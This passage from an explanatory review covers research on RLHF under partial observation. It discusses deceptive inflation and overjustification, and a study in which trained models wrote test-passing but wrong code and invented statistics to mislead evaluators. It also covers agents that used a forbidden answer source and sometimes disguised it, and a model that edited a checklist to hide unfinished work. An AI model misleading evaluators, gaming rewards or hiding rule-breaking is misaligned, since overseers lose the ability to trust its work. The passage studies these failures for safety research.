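Studies more often report the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that evaluators approve. Lang and colleagues relate this rate to the theory by noting that if training leaves the share of right answers unchanged but evaluators approve more answers, the false positive rate must rise, the false negative rate must fall, or both.

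Approve-or-reject judgements can miss changes in an evaluator's confidence. Suppose an evaluator is 75% sure that a correct answer is correct, and a longer explanation makes them completely sure. In the theory, the underestimation error for that answer falls from 0.25 to 0. But the evaluator approves the answer either way, so the test records no change. This matters most for overjustification, which requires the underestimation error to fall.

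### Answers judged against the clock

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured most of what such a test needs. They trained language models with about 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

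Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, judged the reading answers. They could see the passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), and had three minutes per answer. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases.

There were three training runs:

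- For the reading task, one run used a general reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots.
- Another run on the same task used a reward model trained on people's judgements of arguments about such passages.
- For programming, there were too few human judgements to train a reward model, so a program earned a reward if it passed the two easiest tests.

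The programming reward was meant to imitate the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' judgements, close to the 0.63 correlation between two evaluators. True correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with their judgements.

Wen and colleagues then compared evaluators' judgements on 250 questions before and after the model's training. The evaluators didn't know which model had produced an answer, and none of them saw the same question twice. So they had little chance to adjust their beliefs to the trained model, much like the evaluator in the theory, whose beliefs stay fixed as the policy changes.

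The table gives the changes in percentage points. The last two columns are calculated with the formulas above. Wen and colleagues give an exact change in correctness only for the general reward model. They say correctness barely increased in the other two runs, so the table assumes no change for those.

| Training run | Approval | Correctness | Error rate | Overestimation error | Underestimation error |
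|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | −1.8 | +7.4 | +9.3 | −1.9 |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | about 0 | +15.6 | about +10.8 | about +4.8 |
| Programming | +14.3 | about 0 | +14.4 | about +14.4 | about 0 |

Approval and overestimation error both rose in all three runs, so each trained model shows deceptive inflation relative to the model it started from. The assumption about correctness makes little difference to this result. If correctness really rose by 2 points in the programming run, overestimation error rose by about 13.4 points instead of 14.4.

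The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved, also rose after training. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, it rose from 46.7% to 70.2% with the general reward model and from 41.0% to 65.1% with the task-specific reward model. In programming, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

Underestimation error shows no such pattern. In the reading run with the task-specific reward model, it appears to have risen, which would mean that evaluators rejected more right answers as well as approving more wrong ones. It could have fallen in that run only if correctness had dropped by almost 10 points. With the general reward model, underestimation error and correctness both fell by less than 2 points, so that run technically meets the definition of overjustification too. But if evaluators rejected right answers on about 20% of the 250 questions, that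 share alone would have a standard error of about 2.5 points.

Lang and colleagues note that the study doesn't show a fall in the false negative rate. They expect one to appear eventually with more models and a broader set of tasks. A rise in overestimation error is enough to satisfy the theorem without such a fall.

The evaluators also rated their confidence on a five-step scale from 0% to 100%, which could in principle reveal smaller changes that approvals miss. But their pay distorted these ratings. In the programming task, a correct decision earned $9 at full confidence and $4 at 75%, while a wrong one earned $1 at full confidence and $2 at 75%. An evaluator who thought they had more than a one-in-six chance of being right would therefore earn more on average by claiming full confidence than 75%. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage evaluators from choosing 50%, and they warn against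 reading the ratings as probabilities. They count an answer as approved only if the evaluator's confidence in it is above 50%, so being unsure counts as rejecting it.

Error rates rose for most evaluators (71% with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming), so a few gullible or careless people don't explain the results. The programming evaluators also spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds on average instead of 540, and wrote slightly more tests.

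### How wrong answers came to look right

The programming task resembles the theory most closely, because evaluators learned what a program did mainly by running a few tests. A program that passes those tests but fails on harder cases gives them the same results as a correct one. After training, some wrong programs passed all three to five of an evaluator's tests, while wrong programs from the starting model typically failed the first. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The starting model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but the evaluator easily found its mistake.

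The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so evaluators relied even more on their tests. Training had not rewarded the model for readable or unreadable code as such.

In the reading task, the model invented evidence both before and after training, but more convincingly after. The trained model supported one wrong answer about the economics of open-access publishing with made-up statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason to agree. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed its mistakes.

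These evaluators could in principle have checked the passage but lacked the time, a constraint that Lang and colleagues leave out of their model. The error formulas still apply, because they depend only on the gap between the evaluator's estimate and the truth. The remedy may differ, however, because someone with three minutes to read would not benefit from another 5,000 tokens of text the way someone who can't see the ball benefits from another camera angle.

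Wen and colleagues also tried to detect misleading programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Similar probes had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it when a trigger appeared. On the model trained with the programming reward, the probe did little better than guessing. That model may have had no internal signal that marked an answer as misleading, and the definition of deceptive inflation does not require one. The probe may also have tested for the wrong signal.

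### A reward model that never saw the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later challenged the explanation for these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They examined the code and found that the reward models in the reading task never received the passage and scored each answer using only the question, the two options and the model's argument. The model being trained received only about the first 482 tokens of the passage. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to compare the shortened passages with the full ones, it judged that about 86–88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question.

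This left the model little chance of improving honestly. Guessing would get 50% of answers right, and the model got about 52% right before training and about 50% afterwards. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

The shortened passages largely ruled out raising J_obs by achieving more, so more persuasive arguments were almost the only way to earn a higher reward.

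Chandna and colleagues then used the general reward model and gave the full passage to both it and the model in training. They also switched to a newer language model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason step by step before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the other changes but went back to the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full passage accounts for most of the improvement.

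The run with shortened passages showed no reward hacking, which the study defines as a rise in the learned reward together with a fall in accuracy. This doesn't rule out deceptive inflation, which can occur without a fall in accuracy. If answers earn more reward while their accuracy stays near 50%, their scores improve but their quality doesn't.

The rerun is also the only experiment discussed here that varies how much the source of the reward can see, but it changes what the model in training can see at the same time. To test the theory's case, in which only the evaluator's view is limited, researchers would have to give the full passage to the model and withhold it from the reward model. The theory predicts that the model would then learn to find the right answer only to the extent that right answers are easier to argue for convincingly.

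The LessWrong version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say they deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. They add that common training software often shortens inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the largest laboratories may have the same problem.

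Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper mentions none of this and presents its training setup as standard practice. Their objection seems right, and it weakens the study as evidence about ordinary RLHF. It does less to weaken the study as evidence about the theory. A reward model that scores arguments without access to the passage is an extreme case of partial observation, and the trained model behaved much as the theory predicts.

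The critique also does not refute the finding that people approved more wrong answers from the trained model. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They found that about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task were cut short and that programs were limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect in that task.

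Their rerun also bears on whether the problem affects only weak models that can't honestly improve, a question Lang and colleagues leave open. For the reading task, this appears to be largely true. When they used a better model and gave it the passage, training made its answers more accurate. But a model that can earn a higher reward honestly may still do so dishonestly if that is easier.

### Agents with a forbidden shortcut

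Li and colleagues gave agents such a choice in two tasks. In the search task, an agent answers factual questions by searching, but it can also access a forbidden source that contains the correct answers. In the shopping task, an agent buys products from an online store and has two restricted tools that make this easier. The reward depends on the outcome, so whoever assigns it doesn't see whether the agent broke the rules.

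In a third task, the agent role-plays a professional whose private work log records a serious mistake or deliberate misconduct. A user who knows only the consequences asks for an explanation, and the agent decides how much to admit. Unlike the user, the reward model that scores the answer receives the whole log and the agent's reasoning.

The table compares three small models before and after reinforcement learning for task success alone.

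| Model | Role-playing: deceptive answers | Search: used forbidden source | Search: disguised that use | Shopping: restricted tool uses per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 88% → 93% | 0.2% → 99.7% | 0.1% → 14.6% | 5.17 → 1.02 |
| Qwen3-4B | 81% → 77% | 0.9% → 99.9% | 0.1% → 7.4% | 1.52 → 1.05 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69% → 31% | 0.1% → 100% | 0% → 5.2% | 1.38 → 1.16 |

Li and colleagues write that this training drives deception to nearly 100% in all three tasks, but their results clearly support this only for search. In shopping, the agents used a restricted tool about once per episode after training, which may mean that they used one in nearly every episode. But they had used these tools more often before training, so training did not introduce the behaviour. In role-playing, the deception rate barely changed for two models and fell by more than half for the third.

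The results for the search agents are a clear case of deceptive inflation if an answer from the forbidden source has no value to the user. Before training, the agents answered between 16% and 33% of questions correctly without breaking the rule. After training, they did so for almost none, so on that assumption nearly every rewarded answer was overrated. Unlike the model with the shortened passages, the agents could have succeeded honestly, but the forbidden source was more reliable.

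The trained agents disguised the forbidden material as ordinary search results in only 5% to 15% of runs. In the other runs, someone who read the agent's output might have noticed the violation, but the reward did not depend on whether anyone did.

The contrast with role-playing, where the reward model had the full record, fits the idea that training encourages hidden actions, but it is weak evidence because the tasks also differ in many other ways. Li and colleagues point out that a reward model can receive every token and still fail to distinguish an honest explanation from a subtly misleading one. The role-playing rates are also uncertain, because the margins of error are wide and the rates come from another AI model, GPT-5.6-Sol, which agreed with human judges on 93.3% of a sample of 480 answers.

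An earlier experiment rewarded hidden changes more directly. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained a model that could alter a checklist without the user seeing. Lang and colleagues write that the model earned a high reward if it gave a desirable answer and changed a file to make that answer appear true, and that reinforcement learning pushed it to do so. Wen and colleagues object that the rewards were designed to be exploited. The experiment shows that training can reinforce such behaviour, but it does not measure how often ordinary training would.

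When a model learns directly from its users, their approval serves as the evaluator's estimate. Li and colleagues cite Williams and colleagues (2025) for evidence that language models can learn to manipulate particular users. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has led models to mislead people in real products. Their critique concerns feedback from paid annotators, which they distinguish from user feedback.

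Omissions from an agent's own reports would be harder to interpret. Suppose an agent mentions obstacles, such as a missing file, less often after training. Its reports would resemble the silent log in the CUDA task, but we could not tell the cause from the omissions alone. Evaluators may have preferred reports without visible problems, or the agent may have learned to write shorter reports for some unrelated reason. To distinguish these explanations, we would need to know what the evaluators saw during training and how they scored reports that mentioned an obstacle.

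### The search for overjustification

There is much less evidence for overjustification, partly because researchers rarely measure underestimation error. Wen and colleagues, Chandna and colleagues, and Li and colleagues do not report it. The search task could not have revealed overjustification because its reward gives full credit for every correct answer, so an agent that finds one honestly never gets too little credit.

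Longer answers might show overjustification, since the verbose log in the Python task was a kind of longer answer. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Singhal and colleagues in which a model trained on upvotes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange learned to write long responses of lower quality. If quality includes everything that users care about, true value fell, which is one condition for overjustification. The other is that evaluators underrated the model's answers less once they were longer.

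Length could also have raised scores by increasing overestimation error. Wen and colleagues cite Kabir and colleagues (2023) as evidence that verbosity leads people to approve flawed answers. An experiment could separate this effect from a reduction in underestimation error by varying the length of right and wrong answers independently. Extra length reduces underestimation error if evaluators approve more right answers because of it and increases overestimation error if they approve more wrong ones, and it could do both.

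The best hint of overjustification comes from an additional experiment by Wen and colleagues. They trained models with a reward based only on correctness, not on imitated human judgement, and had people evaluate the results on 160 of the 250 questions. These models improved at their tasks, but approval rose only slightly or fell. The models trained on imperfect rewards had gained more in approval and less in correctness.

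Lang and colleagues' lemma applies to such a pair of models, because one looks better than the other but is worse. The one that looks better must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the model trained on correctness. This comparison is closer to the theorem than a comparison with the starting model, because the theorem's reference policy is the best one available.

The reading task gives some reason to suspect overjustification. Training on correctness rewarded only the choice of answer, so the model's explanations stayed unconvincing and evaluators often said they were unsure. When the answer was right, their uncertainty added to the underestimation error. A model trained to argue persuasively would have avoided some of that error while getting fewer answers right. But Wen and colleagues report false positives and not false negatives, so we can't tell whether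 this effect occurred or how large it was.

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) trained a model to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a smaller model could verify. People with limited time also found these solutions easier to judge, but the model solved fewer problems than one trained only to get the right answer.

This result looks like the trade-off behind overjustification. If only correct answers matter, J was lower than for the model trained for correctness alone. But the researchers chose to reward checkable solutions, so the result doesn't show that evaluators with a partial view would lead a model to make the same trade-off. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, by contrast, training made programs less readable, because tests counted for more than clarity.

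Whether J fell also depends on how people use the answers. Suppose one model gets 90% of its answers right, but people reject a fifth of the right ones because they can't follow them. A second model, whose answers are easier to check, gets 80% right, and people reject only 5% of those. The underestimation error is 18% for the first model and 4% for the second. If J counts every right answer, it falls by 10 points, so the second model meets the definition of overjustification. But if J counts only the right answers people approve and use, it rises from 72% to 76%.

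## What is gained by modelling the evaluator's beliefs

Naive reward learning treats a comparison as a judgement of what the agent did, but an evaluator who sees only part of a run is judging what they think the agent did. A learner given the evaluator's beliefs can use them to try to infer what the evaluator values. Lang and colleagues study the most favourable version of this idea, in which the learner is given the exact belief matrix B. This is enough to find the best policy in some tasks, but in others very different rewards fit the feedback equally well, and some of them lead to worse behaviour than naive learning does.

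### Crediting comparisons to what the evaluator believed

Belief-aware reward learning adds one step to the usual method. As before, the reward model scores each state, and the scores along a trajectory add up to its predicted return. The naive method puts these predicted returns straight into the Boltzmann rule. The belief-aware method first averages them over the trajectories that could lie behind each observation:

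predicted observation return = sum over trajectories of (probability the evaluator gives it) × (predicted return)

The difference between two of these averages then goes into the Boltzmann rule. Training uses the same loss function as Christiano and colleagues to adjust the state scores until the predicted choice probabilities match the evaluator's choices. The extra step is only to multiply by B, so standard training methods still work.

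In the robot hand example, the evaluator thinks a real grasp is three times as likely as a hover, and naive learning scores both 3 higher than a plain miss. Belief-aware learning, with a plain miss set to 0, looks for scores that satisfy

0.75 × grasp + 0.25 × hover = 3

If the reward depends only on whether the hand is holding the ball, a hover is worth the same as a miss, so the grasp must be worth 4. This value is correct, even though it was learned from an evaluator who could not tell a grasp from a hover. But if the reward model can score hovering separately, a grasp worth 0 and a hover worth 12 fit the equation just as well, and an agent trained on those scores would hover on purpose.

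### What no amount of feedback can settle

Lang and colleagues call a return function feedback-compatible if an evaluator who held it would make every choice with the same probability as the real evaluator. With unlimited comparisons, the feedback-compatible return functions are exactly those that minimise the belief-aware loss. This assumes that every possible observation appears in the comparisons and that the model can represent any reward function. Theorem 5.2 uses two ideas from linear algebra to describe these return functions.

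The kernel of B contains every change to the returns that the evaluator's averaging cancels out. For example, lowering the value of a grasp by 1 and raising that of a hover by 3 leaves the evaluator's estimate of the clip unchanged, because 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 3 = 0. All their choices therefore stay the same.

The matrix Γ adds up state rewards along each trajectory, so its image is the set of return functions that some reward function can produce. If the same few states appear in many trajectories, the returns of those trajectories cannot vary independently, which rules out many return functions.

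The ambiguity is the overlap of the two, meaning the changes that the evaluator's averaging cancels out and that a reward function can also produce. The theorem states that a return function G̃ is feedback-compatible if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c

where G is the true return function, G′ belongs to the ambiguity and c is a constant.

The proof starts from the fact that the sigmoid function gives different probabilities for different inputs. If G̃ and G lead to the same choice probabilities, they must therefore give the same difference in observation return between any two observations, so their observation returns differ by a single constant c. Each row of B sums to 1, so averaging with B leaves a constant unchanged, and G̃ − G − c must average to zero for every observation. This difference is therefore in the kernel of B, and it is also in the image because reward functions can produce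 G̃, G and any constant. Conversely, adding a member of the ambiguity and a constant to G leaves the differences between observation returns unchanged, so the choice probabilities stay the same.

If the evaluator sees everything, B leaves every return unchanged, and its kernel contains only the zero function. The theorem then reduces to Skalse and colleagues' result that comparisons determine the returns up to a constant. Under partial observation, the remaining ambiguity, unlike potential shaping, can change how trajectories rank and therefore which policy is best.

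### A compatible reward that does worse than naive learning

Example C.29 in the appendix shows how badly a choice among compatible rewards can turn out. In a concrete version, an agent can store a file on one of three servers. Servers A and B leave the same log entry, and server C leaves a different one. An evaluator who sees the shared entry considers A and B equally likely.

| Server | True return | Naive learning | A feedback-compatible alternative |
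|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 1 | −4 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The returns of A and B average 1 in every column, so the evaluator would make the same choices under any column. Naive learning gets every value right and chooses C. A belief-aware learner that settled on the last column would choose A and lose 2. The loss could be much larger, because some compatible reward ranks A above C no matter how valuable C is. Example C.31 shows that this also holds if A is the worst of the three.

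As with naive learning, testing the reward model on new comparisons would not reveal the mistake.

### Why one installation task keeps an ambiguity and the other does not

In the CUDA task, a successful installation leaves the same log and has a return of 11 whether or not the agent suppresses errors. But the feedback gives only the average of the two returns, weighted by the evaluator's belief about which command the agent used.

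Suppose the evaluator finds the two commands equally likely. A learner could then credit a success with errors suppressed with 12 and a success with normal logging with 10. If half of the installations succeed and r, the extra harm of a hidden failure, is 1, the two policies score

hide errors: 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.5

log errors: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3

The agent hides its errors even though the learner has the right value for every failure and a perfect model of the evaluator. An error of 1 in the learner's value for each success is enough to cause this, and no comparison can correct that error.

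Lang and colleagues work out this ambiguity, but the same method reveals another. To keep the algebra simple, the paper assumes that the evaluator is equally suspicious of an empty log and of one that shows only the driver. In both cases the evaluator averages over an agent that stopped and an agent that hid a failure. If p_H, the probability they assign to a hidden failure, is 0.5, then raising the value of stopping by 2 and lowering the value of a hidden failure by 2 leaves both averages unchanged. If the evaluator suspected one log more than the other, no such pair of changes would preserve both averages, and this second ambiguity would disappear.

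The NumPy task has no ambiguity. Only two trajectories share a log: one stops after installing Python, and the other also installs NumPy quietly. The evaluator's values for the other logs determine the value of stopping. The evaluator values a visible failed NumPy installation at 0 with Python and −1 without it, so Python adds 1, and stopping after Python must also be worth 1.

The learner can then solve for the quiet installation. Suppose p_D, the evaluator's trust that NumPy installed quietly, is 0.1. They value the log that shows only Python at 1.5, so

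0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (quiet success) = 1.5

which gives a quiet success its true return of 6. The evaluator's distrust no longer lowers the learned value, because the learner knows how distrustful they are.

### Belief-aware learning in simulation

Lang and colleagues also ran their simulated training with belief-aware learning. Both learners used logistic regression to fit one score per state to the evaluator's exact choice probabilities, but only the belief-aware learner received the true B. In each setting, all ten runs produced the same policy.

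The table shows what the agent did after installing the driver or Python, with the true objective J in brackets. The value of r is 1 throughout.

| Task | Naive learning | Belief-aware learning | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, success chance 0.5, p_H = 0.5 | Hides errors (3) | Hides errors (3) | Logs errors (3.5) |
| CUDA, success chance 0.1, p_H = 0.9 | Tries CUDA, logs errors (−2.5) | Stops (1) | Stops (1) |
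| NumPy, success chance 0.5, p_D = 0.9 | Stops (1) | Installs quietly (3) | Installs quietly (3) |
| NumPy, success chance 0.5, p_D = 0.1 | Installs with verbose log (2.5) | Installs quietly (3) | Installs quietly (3) |

Naive learning failed in all four settings, while belief-aware learning found the best policy in three. The theory predicts the two NumPy results but does not guarantee the success in the CUDA task, because the ambiguity remains there. Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck.

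The luck may have a simple explanation. Suppose that, of all the sets of scores that fit the feedback, the learner ends up with the one whose squares have the smallest sum, as basic gradient descent does if all scores start at zero. Suppose also that the evaluator finds the two installation commands equally likely after a success. The fitted scores then imply the following returns, on a scale where a logged failure is worth its true −4.

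| CUDA setting | Stopping | Hidden failure | Policy that looks best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success chance 0.5, p_H = 0.5 | −0.88 (really 1) | −3.12 (really −5) | Hide errors |
| Success chance 0.1, p_H = 0.9 | 2.05 (really 1) | −5.12 (really −5) | Stop |

The experiment produced these policies. If this is the explanation, the failure in the first setting comes from the silent logs rather than the two kinds of success. This remains a guess, because the experiment used a different optimiser, Adam, which may not find the smallest scores. Still, the outcome can depend on details of training unrelated to what the evaluator wants.

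In the three settings where belief-aware training succeeded, the evaluator would still rate the better agent lower than the naive one.

| Task | J_obs, naive | J_obs, belief-aware |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA, p_H = 0.9 | −2.5 | −4.4 |
| NumPy, p_D = 0.9 | 5.5 | 2.75 |
| NumPy, p_D = 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.75 |

If a company tested the two agents by asking the same evaluators which they preferred, it would keep the wrong one. It would need some measure of the true return to see the improvement.

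### Acting cautiously under ambiguity

If several rewards fit the feedback, a learner could choose a policy that does reasonably well under all of them. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) proposes an approach of this general kind for rewards that fit the data equally well. A simple version is to pick the policy with the best worst case. This works well in the server example, where the learner would pick C because its value is certain, while A and B could each be arbitrarily bad.

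In the CUDA task, the same rule strangely favours a policy that does worse than always hiding errors. If the possible rewards are unbounded, a policy avoids an arbitrarily bad worst case only if it produces look-alike trajectories in the proportions the evaluator expects. When the success chance is 0.5 and the evaluator thinks the possible trajectories behind each ambiguous log are equally likely, the best such policy installs the driver and then hides errors 40% of the time, logs them 40% of the time and stops 20% of the time. Its J and J_obs are both 2.8, because it makes the evaluator's beliefs true on average, but the agent would get 3 by always hiding its errors.

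A little knowledge about the task helps more than this kind of caution. If the learner assumes that a success is worth the same with either command, and that a hidden failure is never better than a visible one, then hiding errors can't score higher than logging them. These assumptions seem safe for installing software, but they don't come from the feedback, so someone has to think of them.

### Noise that can be undone

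Blind spots and noise affect the learner differently. Example C.30 in the paper has two actions, which we can picture as two settings on a machine, worth −1 and 2. An indicator shows the right setting two times out of three and the wrong one otherwise. An evaluator who starts out finding both equally likely values the two readings at

(2/3) × (−1) + (1/3) × 2 = 0 and (1/3) × (−1) + (2/3) × 2 = 1

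With β at 1, the evaluator prefers the second reading 73% of the time, which implies a difference of 1 between the readings. B implies that the readings differ by only a third as much as the settings do, so a learner given B correctly infers a difference of 3 between the settings. No ambiguity remains, even though the evaluator is never sure which setting they are looking at.

The learner can do this because B is invertible, so different returns always give different observation returns. B would not be invertible if the indicator showed the same reading for both settings. More generally, if each trajectory determines its observation and two trajectories look alike, there are more trajectories than observations. Averaging must then give some different returns the same observation returns, and only the limits that the image of Γ places on possible returns can rule out an ambiguity.

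It isn't enough for every outcome to produce a different pattern of observations. Lang and colleagues give a counterexample with three outcomes and three possible readings.

| Outcome | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| B | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| C | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 |

The readings from C are an even mix of those from A and B. If the evaluator initially considers all three outcomes equally likely, raising the values of A and B by 1 and lowering that of C by 2 does not change their estimate of the outcome's value for any reading. Their feedback therefore cannot determine what C is worth relative to A and B, even though enough readings from any one outcome would identify it.

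### Hidden states that last for different times

An evaluator's feedback can determine the value of each of two states even if the evaluator can never tell them apart. Example C.32 shows this with states that typically last for different lengths of time. Suppose a server sometimes goes offline, and an update and a crash are equally likely causes. The evaluator sees only whether the server is online. After each hour, an update ends with probability 0.8 and a crash with probability 0.2.

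If the server is offline for one hour, an evaluator who knows these figures thinks an update is 80% likely. If it is offline for two, the chances are even, since 0.2 × 0.8 for an update equals 0.8 × 0.2 for a crash. Let an hour online be worth 0. The evaluator's comparisons then reveal two quantities:

one hour offline: 0.8 × update + 0.2 × crash

two hours offline: update + crash

If the first is −0.4 and the second is −5, an hour of updating must be worth 1 and an hour of crashing −6. If updates and crashes lasted equally long on average, the second equation would be twice the first, and the learner could not determine the two hourly values separately.

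The calculation works only if an hour of crashing is equally bad in a short outage and a long one. The NumPy calculation likewise works only if a failed installation has the same reward with or without Python. Both tasks avoid ambiguity because the same states appear in several trajectories.

Language models lose this advantage if, as is usual, the state includes all the text so far. Each complete response then ends in a unique state, so a reward function can give each response any return. Lang and colleagues prove that this holds more generally whenever trajectories can be ordered so that each contains a state absent from all earlier ones. The image of Γ then includes every return function. If two responses always look the same to the evaluator, their returns remain ambiguous to the learner, even if it knows the evaluator's beliefs exactly. Including all the text in the state therefore lets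 a reward model represent G_obs accurately but makes G harder to recover.

### When the learner does not know what the evaluator saw

So far the learner has had access to the observation each choice was based on. That is realistic if the evaluator reads a log that the training system also stores, but less so if the evaluator is a person watching a robot from across a room.

Nothing changes if each trajectory always produces the same observation, because a learner with access to the trajectory can compute what the evaluator saw. If observations are random, the learner has only the frequency with which the evaluator prefers one trajectory to another, averaged over what the evaluator might have seen. It has to undo this averaging before it can account for the evaluator's beliefs.

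In the machine example, suppose the learner knows the settings but not the readings. The evaluator now prefers the better setting only 57.7% of the time, because the indicator is often wrong. If x is the probability that they prefer the second reading to the first, the learner can calculate that

0.577 = (1 + x) / 3

so x is about 0.73, as before, and the rest of the calculation goes through. A naive learner would turn 57.7% directly into a difference of 0.31, about a tenth of the true one. Lang and colleagues prove that this recovery works whenever the matrix of observation probabilities loses no information about the choices. The learner has to know that matrix as well as B.

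### Small errors in the assumed beliefs

In practice nobody would know B exactly. Theorem 5.4 states that if there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in B leads to only a small error in the inferred return. Let ρ be an upper limit on the size of the error in B, measured by how much the error matrix can stretch a list of returns. The theorem gives

size of the error in the return ≤ ρ × (size of G) × Q

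where Q depends only on the true B and the structure of the task. The error in any policy's J is no larger than this. A policy that is optimal for the inferred return therefore has a regret of at most twice the bound.

The proof shows how large Q can be:

Q = XY × (12XY² + 1)

Y is the largest factor by which B can stretch a return function that a reward can produce. X is large if B shrinks some of these functions almost to zero, and recovering them then magnifies errors.

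For the machine with the unreliable indicator, Y is 1 and X is 9, so Q is 981. Suppose the learner assumes that the evaluator trusts the indicator 66% of the time instead of two thirds, an error of size about 0.013. The inferred return is then wrong by only about 4% of the size of G, but the bound allows an error 13 times the size of G. A sharper bound in the paper for square, invertible belief matrices replaces 981 with 18, which limits the error to 24% of the size of G. The theorem therefore shows that a better model of the evaluator improves accuracy, but its general bound is too loose for a developer to work out how accurate the model has to be.

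The NumPy task shows that the required accuracy can be high. If the true p_D is 0.1 but the learner assumes a value q, it infers that a quiet success is worth 1 + 0.5/q. A verbose success is worth 5, so the learner prefers the quiet installation only if q is below 0.125. If the learner assumes 0.13, the agent goes back to writing verbose logs. With a trusting evaluator whose p_D is 0.9, the inferred value is 1 + 4.5/q, which is above 5 for every possible q. A distrustful evaluator gives little weight to a quiet success, so their feedback reveals little about its value.

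Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied the same problem for models of human behaviour in general. They constructed small, adversarially chosen biases in behaviour that lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also found reasonable assumptions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model. Theorem 5.4 gives the same kind of proportional bound for errors in the model of the evaluator's beliefs. It assumes there is no ambiguity, which rules out changes to the reward that have no effect on the feedback. But the constant Q in the bound can still be very large when some change has almost no effect.

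The theorem covers only errors in B. It assumes that the evaluator follows the Boltzmann rule and that the learner has unlimited comparisons. Zolnouri and Cayci allow for limited comparisons, but the beliefs in their model are the learner's own estimates of hidden states. They point out that beliefs let a reward model distinguish histories that end in the same observation, but whether this improves the learned reward depends on how accurate the beliefs are.

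### Where the beliefs would come from

It is difficult to learn B from the same comparisons as the reward instead of assuming it. In the CUDA task, an evaluator values the silent log after the driver at 1 − p_H × (5 + r), so their choices reveal only the product p_H × (5 + r). If the product is 3, they might think a hidden failure is 50% likely and slightly worse than a visible one (r = 1), or 30% likely and much worse (r = 5).

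A wrong guess about p_H can change what the agent does. If the learner overestimates how much people suspect hidden failures, it underestimates how much they mind them. Suppose the learner knows the value of everything except a hidden failure, the evaluator's true p_H is 0.5, and r is 1. If the learner assumes that p_H is 0.75, it infers that 5 + r is 4, so r is −1. It concludes that the evaluator prefers hidden failures to visible ones, and the agent hides its errors.

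*Attention Limited Reward Learning* proves a similar result about evaluators who do not give every comparison their full attention. The 2026 paper models each choice using the difference in reward between the options, an attention multiplier that scales this difference, and a default that favours one option regardless of reward. If an evaluator prefers one option 88% of the time, the difference could be 2 with a multiplier of 1, 4 with a multiplier of 0.5, or 0 with the whole preference coming from the default. For any proposed reward, some set of defaults fits the data perfectly. A larger reward model, a prior over rewards or more comparisons of the same kind cannot settle which explanation is right.

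Economists have met the same difficulty in studying how people make decisions over time. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that behaviour alone does not determine both what people want and what they believe. In its example of professional tennis, researchers can reasonably assume that players want to win the game, which fixes the reward. If researchers also restrict the form of the players' beliefs, they can infer from where players serve how the players think each serve affects their chances.

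Developers could try something similar with evaluators by paying them to judge logs from tasks where everyone agrees what each outcome is worth, and inferring from their choices how often they suspect a hidden failure. The resulting estimate of p_H would help developers interpret the same evaluators' feedback on tasks where their values are unknown. This would work only if the evaluators were equally suspicious in both kinds of task, and if their suspicion did not change as they got to know the agent.

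Even then, for a realistic agent, B would be too large to write down. The CUDA task has only eight trajectories and five possible logs, but an agent that takes 100 actions, with ten options each time, can produce up to 10¹⁰⁰ trajectories. No evaluator has a separate belief about each of them, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* replaces beliefs about whole trajectories with beliefs about a smaller number of features.

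## Beliefs about features instead of whole trajectories

Someone who has reviewed a long coding session might think the program probably works and the code looks safe. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, by Leon Lang and Patrick Forré, builds a theory on beliefs of this kind. Lang was also the first author of the paper that defined deceptive inflation and overjustification. In the theory, the evaluator cares about a limited number of features, and the learner needs to know only how strongly the evaluator believes each one is present.

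### True strengths and believed strengths

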